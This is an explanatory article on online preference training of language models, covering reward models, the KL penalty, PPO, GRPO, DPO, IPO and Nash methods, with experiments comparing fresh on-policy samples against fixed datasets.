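# Online alignment of language models with human and AI feedback during training

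## The training loop: who gives feedback, and when

Online alignment trains a language model on judgements of its own latest responses, which people or other AI models make while training is still running. A simpler method uses judgements made before training, often of responses that a different model wrote. Both methods descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for teaching a model qualities that people recognise but struggle to write down as rules, such as tact or the right amount of detail.

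Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied the right name, then went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers until it keeps to a question-and-answer format. Preference training then shows it which of two answers is better. This also teaches it what to avoid, which imitation alone does not. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT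 followed, used roughly 10,000 example answers, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

Training recipes have since grown, and Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as going through many rounds. These include a newer kind of reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, in which a program checks the answer, so nobody has to judge it. Preference training is still used for qualities that a program can't check.

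### One prompt through the loop

The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) illustrates the training loop with a user who asks which places to visit in Paris.

1. The policy generates two responses. Generation involves some randomness, so they differ: one recommends Notre-Dame, the other advises the user to skip Paris and tour the countryside.
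2. An annotator, either a person or an AI model, reads both and picks the better one. The two responses and the verdict make up a preference pair.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the preferred response gains probability relative to the other.
4. The adjusted model receives the next prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The fourth step matters most here. Each new pair comes from a model already trained on the earlier corrections, so the annotator works on the model's current faults.

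The loop also needs many judgements. Guo and colleagues updated their policy on batches of 128 for up to about 12,000 steps, which required about 1.5 million judgements in the longest runs. They used PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model, to make them. Few developers could afford to have people make that many, so they usually train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict annotators' judgements and then scores responses in their place. The second step of the loop becomes a calculation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well.

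### Turning comparisons into scores

To make a reward model, developers typically take a copy of the language model and fit it with a new output layer that produces a single number, the reward r. Annotators, however, supply only choices. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

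If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 5 and 4 give the same chances as rewards of 1 and 0. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate one player's chance of beating another from the difference in their points.

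Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss is −log P(the choice the annotator made). If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B, and the correction to the scores is larger in the second case.

The formula is convenient but fits people imperfectly. It implies that annotators almost never err when one response is far better, whereas real annotators sometimes misread or misclick however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. A deeper restriction is that a single score per response forces preferences to be transitive. If a group of annotators prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives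 this restriction as its reason for looking beyond the standard method.

With rewards in hand, the policy could simply chase the highest score. Developers hold it back with a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is normally the model as it was before preference training. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. A larger β penalizes this movement more. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy now gives twenty times as often as the reference did loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, from its score.

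According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the penalty keeps the responses varied and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In some of the paper's tasks, annotators judged only the style of a passage, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two responses have rewards that differ by 1, this shifts the odds between them by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore makes the policy depend heavily on the reward model, including its errors, which can lead to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts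 from the same objective but trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Feedback is online if annotators judge the policy's new responses during training, and offline if they made all their judgements before training began. A response is on-policy if the current version of the policy generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model or an older version. Discussions of this subject often conflate when the responses were judged with which model generated them.

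Standard RLHF shows why on-policy sampling and online human feedback need separate names. Annotators compare responses, mostly from the initial model, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and freeze it. The policy then generates new responses throughout training, and the reward model scores each one. These responses are all on-policy, but annotators may have made their last judgement before the policy's first update.

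The literature disagrees on whether to call this case online. Shangmin Guo and colleagues do, because the reward model scores each response as it is generated. In an introduction to preference training, Guo and Xiong call it on-policy but offline, because nobody consults the annotators again. A 2025 survey, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, likewise reserves "online" for RLHF that can collect more preference data during training.

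That stricter usage is more informative because a frozen reward model is a fixed function of old comparisons. When the policy starts to write in a new way, the reward model can only extrapolate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the most common practice in RLHF is to score responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Being on-policy is also a matter of degree. Large training systems generate text on one set of processors and update the weights on another, and synchronising the two after every step would slow training badly. Lambert notes that exact synchronisation is impossible anyway, because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Developers therefore use samples from a recent version of the model and correct for the mismatch mathematically.

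### From one dataset to continuous updating

Between judging everything in advance and judging every batch lies a range of schedules.

| Arrangement | Source of the responses in each update | Date of the annotators' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Another model, or an older version of the policy | Before training |
| Reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model | The current policy | Before training |
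| Periodic collection | The current policy, or the policy as it stood when the round began | Between rounds of training |
| Continuous updating | The current policy | Throughout training |

Periodic collection is the usual compromise when people judge the responses. In Guo and Xiong's account, Anthropic trained an early version of its assistant Claude this way. The company trained the best policy it could on all the comparisons so far, had people compare that policy's responses, and added the results to the old data. It then trained a new reward model and a new policy, starting again from the initial model. Meta followed a similar cycle for Llama 2 and kept publicly available comparisons in the training data throughout. Repeating the cycle is useful because an improved policy writes good responses that the initial model would rarely produce, and a reward model needs examples of those responses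 to rank them properly.

Collecting feedback more often may also allow a weaker KL penalty. Guo and Xiong point out that InstructGPT, which drew most of its comparisons from the initial model, worked best with a penalty coefficient β of about 0.02, while Anthropic, which seems to have collected feedback much more often, used 0.001. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two reward models may score on different scales.

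How often a training loop can collect feedback depends on who or what provides it. Hired people are the original source of judgements, but they are slow and expensive. Reward models are fast enough to score every response but add no independent judgement. AI annotators are language models that compare responses according to written instructions. They can keep pace with continuous updates to the model being trained, and a developer can change what they reward by editing the instructions. Users of a deployed product judge answers in passing, when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two drafts. They are numerous and see what the current model writes, but nobody has trained them to judge or assigned them the prompts.

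### Where the method came from

Researchers were asking people for feedback during training before they used the method on chatbots. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without seeing the true score. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model. Software sent a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the person chose one, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared. The reward model kept refitting to all the answers so far. Requests for comparisons became less frequent as training went on.

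People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed almost as well as when they were trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more uneven. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

The same experiments also tested timing. Agents performed poorly when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early play and captured only part of the game. A program that read the true score supplied the judgements in this test, so human error cannot explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback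 has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". But their agents began with random behaviour, and clips of random play reveal little about skilled play. A pretrained language model starts out competent, so judgements of its first responses should stay useful for longer.

Ziegler and colleagues tested that two years later with GPT-2, a model of 774 million parameters. Annotators picked the best of four responses. In the online version, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a run and paused the policy's training whenever the annotators fell behind. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 judgements of the initial model's text worked as well as 5,000 that included judgements of later text. For summarising Reddit posts, however, with 60,000 labels for each version, annotators preferred the policy with online feedback 71%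 of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 64% according to its table of results. Both figures are uncertain because training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human annotators was expensive.

The live system was also hard to debug, and the researchers often caught bad annotators only after the reward model had been trained on their answers. They decided to work in batches in future: collect judgements, freeze the reward model, train the policy, and collect again.

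## How a judgement changes the model's weights

The training algorithm has to turn each judgement into a change in the policy's weights, whether judgements arrive in batches or continuously. The two main methods are to train a reward model on the judgements and use its scores in a reinforcement learning update, or to update the policy directly on preference pairs. Both are designed to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty.

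### Learning from scores

A reward model scores a finished response, but the policy produced that response through a series of random choices between tokens. A small change in the weights does not slightly alter the text; it alters how probable that text was. Policy-gradient methods rely on an identity that makes this computable:

gradient of the average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(response)]

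Here π(response) is the probability that the policy gives to a response. The identity holds because the average reward is the sum of π × reward over all possible responses, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. In practice, the software samples some responses, gets a score for each, and moves the weights in the direction that makes each response more likely, by an amount proportional to its score. The score is just a number in this update, so no gradient has to pass through the reward model.

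This rule is noisy when it uses raw scores. If all the scores are positive, the update raises the probability of every sampled response, and only averaging over many samples separates good responses from bad ones. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, from each score and uses the difference, called the advantage, in place of the raw score. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities must sum to 1 and a uniform push on all of them cancels out.

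Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A variant named REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) computes each response's advantage by subtracting a baseline, the average score of the other three, from its own score. The best response has a baseline of 0.67 and an advantage of +1.33, so it gains probability. The response that scored 1 equals its baseline and has no effect on the update. The two weakest each have an advantage of −0.67 and lose probability, even though their scores were positive.

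Generating text is slow, so developers like to take several steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, corrects for this with the ratio ρ, the new policy's probability divided by the old one's, and maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and clip() holds the ratio within a narrow band around 1. Take ε = 0.2 and the best response above. The objective rises with ρ until the response has become 20% more likely, then goes flat, and the gradient vanishes. For a response with a negative advantage, the push stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If a bad response has become 30% more likely, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the correction stays fully in force.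 *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. Language-model training usually applies the rule to each token separately, with one to four steps per batch according to Lambert. At the first of those steps every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

PPO also replaces the simple baseline with a value model, which predicts at each token the final reward for the response. Tokens in the same response can then have different advantages, which helps locate the part that went wrong. However, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the value model is typically as large as the policy, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that it is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward.

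*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way to do without it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four scores above have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO normally subtracts it from the reward.

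Dividing by the standard deviation means that scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005 would produce exactly the same four advantages, although gaps that small may be only noise in the reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which makes it equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor. Lambert sees a drawback to dropping it for problems with checkable answers. A prompt on which only one or two attempts succeed also has a low spread, so the division gives it more weight, and it may be the most instructive prompt in the batch.

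Clipping stops a token from contributing once its ratio has moved past the limit, and a rare but important token can reach that limit quickly. Two newer algorithms address this problem. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, and CISPO caps the ratio's weight but keeps every token's gradient. Their developers were training very large models in which per-token ratios are especially erratic, and Lambert expects the algorithms to help less in small experiments.

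### Learning from pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that the same objective can be optimized without a separate reward model or any sampling. Their derivation takes four steps.

1. For a given reward r, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response.
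2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt and share the same Z, so it cancels.
4. What remains is the probability of the annotator's choice, written in terms of the policy alone. Training puts the current policy in place of π\* and minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

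loss = −ln sigmoid(β × (L_chosen − L_rejected)), where L = ln(π/π_ref)

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has a log-ratio L of +2 and the rejected one has −1. The policy now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference gave it, and the rejected response about 0.37 times. The gap between the log-ratios is 3, which β scales to 0.3, so the loss is −ln sigmoid(0.3), or about 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was ln 2, or about 0.69. The policy's implied chance that an annotator prefers the chosen response is still only 57%. Raising it to 90% would take a gap of 22, though in a response of several hundred tokens this can come from many small changes in token probabilities.

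Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the policy ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 in the example. It would be 0.57 if the policy ranked the same pair in the wrong order by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

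The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one also give a loss of 0.55. According to Lambert, a core problem with DPO is that training tends to lower the probability of both responses, and lowers the rejected one further. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator has seen.

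DPO can also widen the reward gap between the two responses in a pair without limit. Most datasets hold one judgement per pair, so the preferred response has a 100% win rate. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that the Bradley-Terry model can match this rate only with an infinite reward gap. Training towards that gap may override the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that the policy can end up giving the same response every time, partly because DPO lacks the smoothing effect of a separately trained reward model.

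Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects this by maximising the probability of winning against a fixed opponent instead of an open-ended reward. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the possible gain from any pair has a ceiling. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts this with DPO, whose implicit reward has no bound and can overwhelm the KL term. The IPO loss is a squared error with a target:

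loss = (L_chosen − L_rejected − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1 the target gap is 5. The pair in the example has a gap of 3 and a loss of 4, down from 25 at the start. If the gap grows beyond 5, the loss rises again, and training moves the gap back toward 5.

IPO solves only part of the problem. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which strengthens the signal from close calls and weakens it when one response is clearly better. IPO also leaves the loophole open because it too controls only the relation between the two responses, a limit that *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies. In online tests reported in *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), IPO won 80% of comparisons on a helpfulness task and DPO won 90%, while on harmlessness IPO was about a point ahead.

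### Running DPO online

Online DPO keeps DPO's formula but samples each pair from the current policy and discards it after one update. If training has shifted probability toward a kind of response that no one has judged, responses of that kind may appear in the next samples, where an annotator can reject them.

No gradient passes through the sampling or the judging. The software treats the two texts and the verdict as fixed data and differentiates only the probabilities that the policy assigns to those texts. The annotator can therefore be a person, a program or a commercial AI model accessed through an interface, which is why Guo and colleagues could use a language model. A slightly different policy would have written different pairs, but online DPO leaves out this dependence, which the policy-gradient identity includes.

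Developers must also choose a reference model. Guo and colleagues kept the initial model as the reference throughout training, so β limits the total distance from the starting point. Other methods reset the reference to the latest policy each round, which limits movement within a round, but small movements can add up over many rounds.

A widely used recipe from 2024 shows the whole pipeline. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, could not afford human annotators during training, so they trained a reward model on public preference datasets and let it stand in for them. They started from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight Meta model, fine-tuned it on example answers, and ran three rounds with 20,000 new prompts in each. A round had four stages:

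1. The policy generated several responses to each prompt, half at a higher sampling temperature for variety. The paper gives both 8 and 16 as the number.
2. The reward model scored them all.
3. The best and the worst response became a preference pair, unless the two were identical.
4. DPO trained the policy on all pairs collected so far, with β at 0.1 and the original fine-tuned model as the reference.

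They evaluated the result on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias towards long answers, was 10.2% after fine-tuning on examples, 22.5% after ordinary offline DPO and 31.3% after the three online rounds. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the scores in the same order were 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1. On the GSM-8K mathematics test they were 74.2, 79.8 and 80.7, so offline DPO alone produced most of the gain. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, barely changed.

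The choice of reward model mattered as much as the online loop. With UltraRM-13B, a public reward model with a stronger bias towards long responses, the same procedure reached 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, below offline DPO. Subtracting a small length penalty from the original reward model's scores raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.1% and shortened responses by about 40%, but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 22.1. Style strongly affects scores on these benchmarks, and Dong and colleagues found that the same model could score 31% or 37% on AlpacaEval 2 depending on how they configured the judge.

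### When preferences go in circles

PPO, GRPO and DPO as usually applied to preferences all assume that each response has a single underlying score. Three annotators can violate that assumption if one ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two judgements out of three. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives all three responses the same score, so the KL-penalised objective leaves the policy unchanged. If the reference model answered A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the trained policy would do the same, and a policy that always answered C would beat it 62% of the time.

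Nash methods replace the score with a game between two policies, in which the payoff is the probability of being preferred. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, that policy answers A, B and C equally often. The game is symmetric: if A wins 67% of the time against B, then B wins 33% of the time against A. One model can therefore play both sides, and algorithms such as self-play preference optimization (SPO and SPPO) train a policy against its own outputs. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that IPO, when run online, is equivalent to Nash-MD, one of the first Nash methods for language models.

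Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, defines a response's reward as its win rate against the policy's current outputs. Each round of training multiplies the response's probability by an exponential of that reward. If the policy starts by mostly producing A, C has the highest win rate and gains probability. Once C dominates, B has the highest win rate, and later A does. The policy keeps cycling through the three responses, but the average of the policies from all rounds converges to the equilibrium, so the mathematical guarantee applies to that mixture.

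Computing exact win rates would take too many comparisons, so the practical version is close to iterated DPO. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses and a stronger teacher model adds a "gold" response. An AI annotator rates them all together. The software keeps only pairs with a wide gap in ratings, mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds, and applies the DPO loss with the latest policy as the reference. The higher-rated response in each pair is the preferred one, even if the policy wrote it and the teacher wrote the other.

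In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation. They ran it in 2024 on two small open-weight models, with about 64,000 prompts split over three rounds and GPT-4o as teacher, annotator and judge. On AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4o, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for offline DPO. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. When a larger open-weight model from the same family did the rating instead, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%.

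Tests with parts of DNO removed suggest where its gains came from. In a separate set of runs, the full method scored 43.9%. Without responses from the teacher, GPT-4o, it scored 37.0%, level with offline DPO, although the two runs differed in data and training budget. Without pairs from earlier rounds, it scored 35.0%, about 10 points below its closest counterpart. Varying the number of samples per prompt from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points, and varying the required rating gap changed it by at most 2.4. Much of DNO's lead over offline DPO therefore seems to depend on learning from GPT-4o's responses, which has little to do with game theory.

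Even that lead is uncertain. Each result comes from a single run, and a judge tends to favour models trained on its own output. Responses also grew longer, from 1,375 to 7,506 characters for Mistral, and removing the teacher's responses hardly changed the win rate before adjustment for length. Most importantly for the theory, Tsai and colleagues did not test cyclic preferences, and they evaluated single checkpoints, whereas the guarantee covers the mixture. Their study supports a particular recipe for building preference pairs but does not show whether Nash methods handle cyclic preferences better in practice.

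### Comparing the methods

| Method | Models in use | New text per prompt | Feedback used in an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model, reward model, reference | One response or more | A score per response, divided among tokens by the value model |
| GRPO and RLOO | Policy, reward model, reference | A group of responses | Each response's score relative to its group |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Policy, reference | None | A stored comparison per pair |
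| Online DPO | Policy, reference, and an annotator or reward model | Two responses or more | A new comparison per pair |
| Practical DNO | Policy, reference, AI annotator, teacher | Several responses, plus the teacher's | Ratings, reduced to pairs with a wide gap |

PPO needs the most memory because it trains two large models and keeps two more for scoring and reference. With a fixed dataset, developers using DPO can compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance and then unload it, which Lambert says halves peak memory. Online pairs are generated during training, so the reference model has to process each new batch. Tsai and colleagues avoided keeping a second copy of the model by training only a small set of added weights and switching them off to recover the reference.

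Generating responses is the main extra computation in online training, but it is not always the slowest step. In each DNO round, four A100 processors spent three to four hours generating responses and six to eight hours training, with about two hours of rating in between. For reasoning models, whose answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens, generation becomes the slowest step.

Evidence on stability favours the simpler methods. In one study, He and colleagues trained models with AI feedback, using three random seeds, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results. On summarisation, PPO won 66% of comparisons, with a spread of 5 points between seeds. RLOO won 80% with a spread of 0.4, and online DPO won 78% with a spread of 1.5. PPO is notoriously sensitive to tuning, which may partly explain its poor result. The study's own method fine-tunes the policy on its own responses, with more weight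 on those that scored well, and needs neither a value model nor preference pairs. It did best on all three tasks, but on summarisation it barely beat fine-tuning on only the top-scoring samples (98.3% against 98.1%).

Other comparisons favour reinforcement learning. An earlier version of Lambert's book cites several, some with controlled data, in which DPO and its relatives were "a hair behind". But Lambert considers the starting model and the data far more important than the algorithm, and DPO remains popular because it is simple to run.

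The methods also differ in how much of each judgement they use. With the four scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, GRPO learns from three responses and uses the size of the gaps. The *RLHF Workflow* recipe would keep only one pair, the best response and one of the worst. Over its three rounds, it reduced at least 480,000 scores to at most 60,000 pairs. That waste is tolerable when a reward model supplies the scores, because a reward model trained on a few tens of thousands of human comparisons can score millions of responses. Online DPO with human annotators would need a new human comparison for every pair.

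## Fresh samples compared with a fixed dataset

Generating and judging new responses throughout training is worthwhile only if it produces a better policy than training on a fixed dataset. This benefit was hard to isolate in early comparisons because online methods often had other advantages, such as a reward model trained on far more preference pairs than the offline methods used.

### An experiment with identical labels

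In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same model to label data for both kinds of algorithm. They started with four public sets of preference pairs: OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model on the original judgements, treated its preferences as correct, and used it to relabel every pair.

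In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a reward model of the same size first trained on those pairs, then judged new pairs the policy generated at every step. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned model and minimised the same IPO loss. The golden model then compared each policy's responses with those of a strong fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

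The result is informative because both policies relied on the same labels, with no new human judgements in the online runs. The offline policy trained on those labels directly, while the online policy learned from a reward model that reproduced them imperfectly. The online policy had no extra information about the golden model's preferences, so any advantage had to come from how training used that information. The main difference was the source of the responses, but the online runs also used a separate reward model, whose role researchers have since examined.

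A policy may score better or worse simply because it has moved further from its starting point. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted the win rates of many checkpoints against their KL divergence from the starting model. Online and offline win rates both rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, the usual sign of over-optimization. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large on summarisation and helpfulness and smaller on the other two. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the lead, because those runs covered several learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online runs used a single configuration.

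### Five explanations tested

Online training might help simply because the policy trains on more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the reward model's labels, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from hardware rounding differences. When the pairs were in random order, the new policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary dataset, although it used the same pairs as the online run. It came close to the online result only on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did not reduce performance, but heavier shuffling did.

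Tang and colleagues also tested whether the old responses were too poor to learn from. They replaced them with pairs from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled these pairs with the golden model. Offline training on the new pairs improved the starting model only slightly. According to the standard theory behind IPO, the trained policy should have been better than the policy that generated the data, but it was far worse. They suspect the problem is the theory's assumption that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, which no real dataset satisfies.

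The third hypothesis was that the separate reward model was better than the offline policies at classifying responses and passed this ability on to the online policies. A policy trained with a pairwise loss can also act as a classifier, by picking whichever of two responses has risen more in probability, or fallen less, relative to the reference model. The reward model was more accurate, reaching 70% to 90% on its training data against a peak of about 70% for the offline policies. But classification accuracy did not predict response quality. The online policies wrote better responses even though they classified less than 50% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation.

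Pairwise losses control only how likely one response is relative to the other, so a policy can learn to rank a pair correctly while becoming less likely to write either response. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell in all their runs, and fell most in the offline ones.

Online pairs consist of responses that the policy is currently likely to give, so a correction directly changes what it writes. Once a fault becomes rare, it disappears from the samples, and further training acts on other differences. The online policies therefore got little training signal for ranking the old pairs. They couldn't reliably rank their own samples either, which suggests that even they were far from optimal.

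The fourth possible cause of the gap was the pairwise loss itself, so Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on two datasets, but on Chatbot Arena the offline policy did as well or slightly better. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the variety of the data seems to explain more of the gap than it did with IPO.

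The final experiments used larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. As the policies grew, the gap between online training and training on the ordinary dataset narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of three tasks. It is unclear whether either gap would close at the size of current models. The experiments used T5 models, which were not state of the art even in 2024.

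Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy than when both came from later checkpoints. A large difference in quality within a pair was not enough. The ordinary dataset was also hard to improve on, probably because the starting policy had been fine-tuned on its responses and wrote similar ones. In both cases the first updates were close to on-policy, although the data stayed fixed.

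### Why better policies produce better data

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a mathematical account of the advantage. They describe each response y by a list of numbers, its features φ(y), and assume that every policy has the form

π_θ(y) ∝ π_0(y) × e^(θ·φ(y))

where π_0 is the initial policy and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. Training has to find θ\*, the weights of the best policy.

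A comparison is useful only for features on which the two responses differ. If a policy almost never includes a worked example, its pairs contain little evidence about whether annotators like worked examples. Kim and colleagues measure this problem with a coverage number C, the smallest number for which

variance of features under the best policy ≤ C × variance of features under the sampling policy

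holds for every feature and every weighted combination of features. If C is 1, the samples vary at least as much as the best policy's responses do. If C is 100, some feature varies a hundred times as much among the best policy's responses as among the samples. A high C therefore means poor coverage. The theorems use the worst value of C for any policy within a distance R of the best one.

Let ε be the error in θ that the developer will accept. If all pairs come from the initial policy, then in the worst case any offline method needs a number of judgements on the order of

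C / ε²

DPO with fresh samples in each round needs on the order of

C × ln(1/ε)

as long as coverage is the main obstacle. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 judgements offline and 230 on-policy, ignoring constants.

The logarithm arises because each round's improvement builds on the last. With a fixed sampling policy, the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of judgements, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many judgements. With fresh samples, a first batch of roughly C judgements moves the policy closer to the best one. Samples from this improved policy give better coverage, so another batch of the same size can shrink the error by a similar factor. A tenfold reduction then takes only a few more rounds.

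But the figure of 230 is too favourable to on-policy training, because the full bound is the larger of C × ln(R/ε) and R²/ε². Since C can't exceed e^(2R), a C of 100 requires an R of at least 2.3, which makes the second term at least 530. On-policy training then reduces the number of judgements by a factor of at most about 19, rather than 43. For very small errors, both methods need a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε², and the reduction levels off at a factor of about C/R².

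The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The feedback source is exact. Each choice follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true probabilities. If the annotator is biased, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences.
- Each batch is large enough, meaning roughly C judgements or more. With less, the first update might not bring the policy any closer to the best one, and nothing compounds.
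- The best policy has the form given above, and its responses vary in every feature.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way as the distance from the best policy grows, and the true rewards stay within a limited range.

Real annotators violate the first assumption, and real language models violate the third. The offline bound is also a worst case for data from the initial policy. A dataset from another model could give better or worse results, depending on that model's coverage.

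Under a slightly stronger condition, the best schedule uses many judgements at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the remaining error is small and hard to measure. The rounds in between can be smaller.

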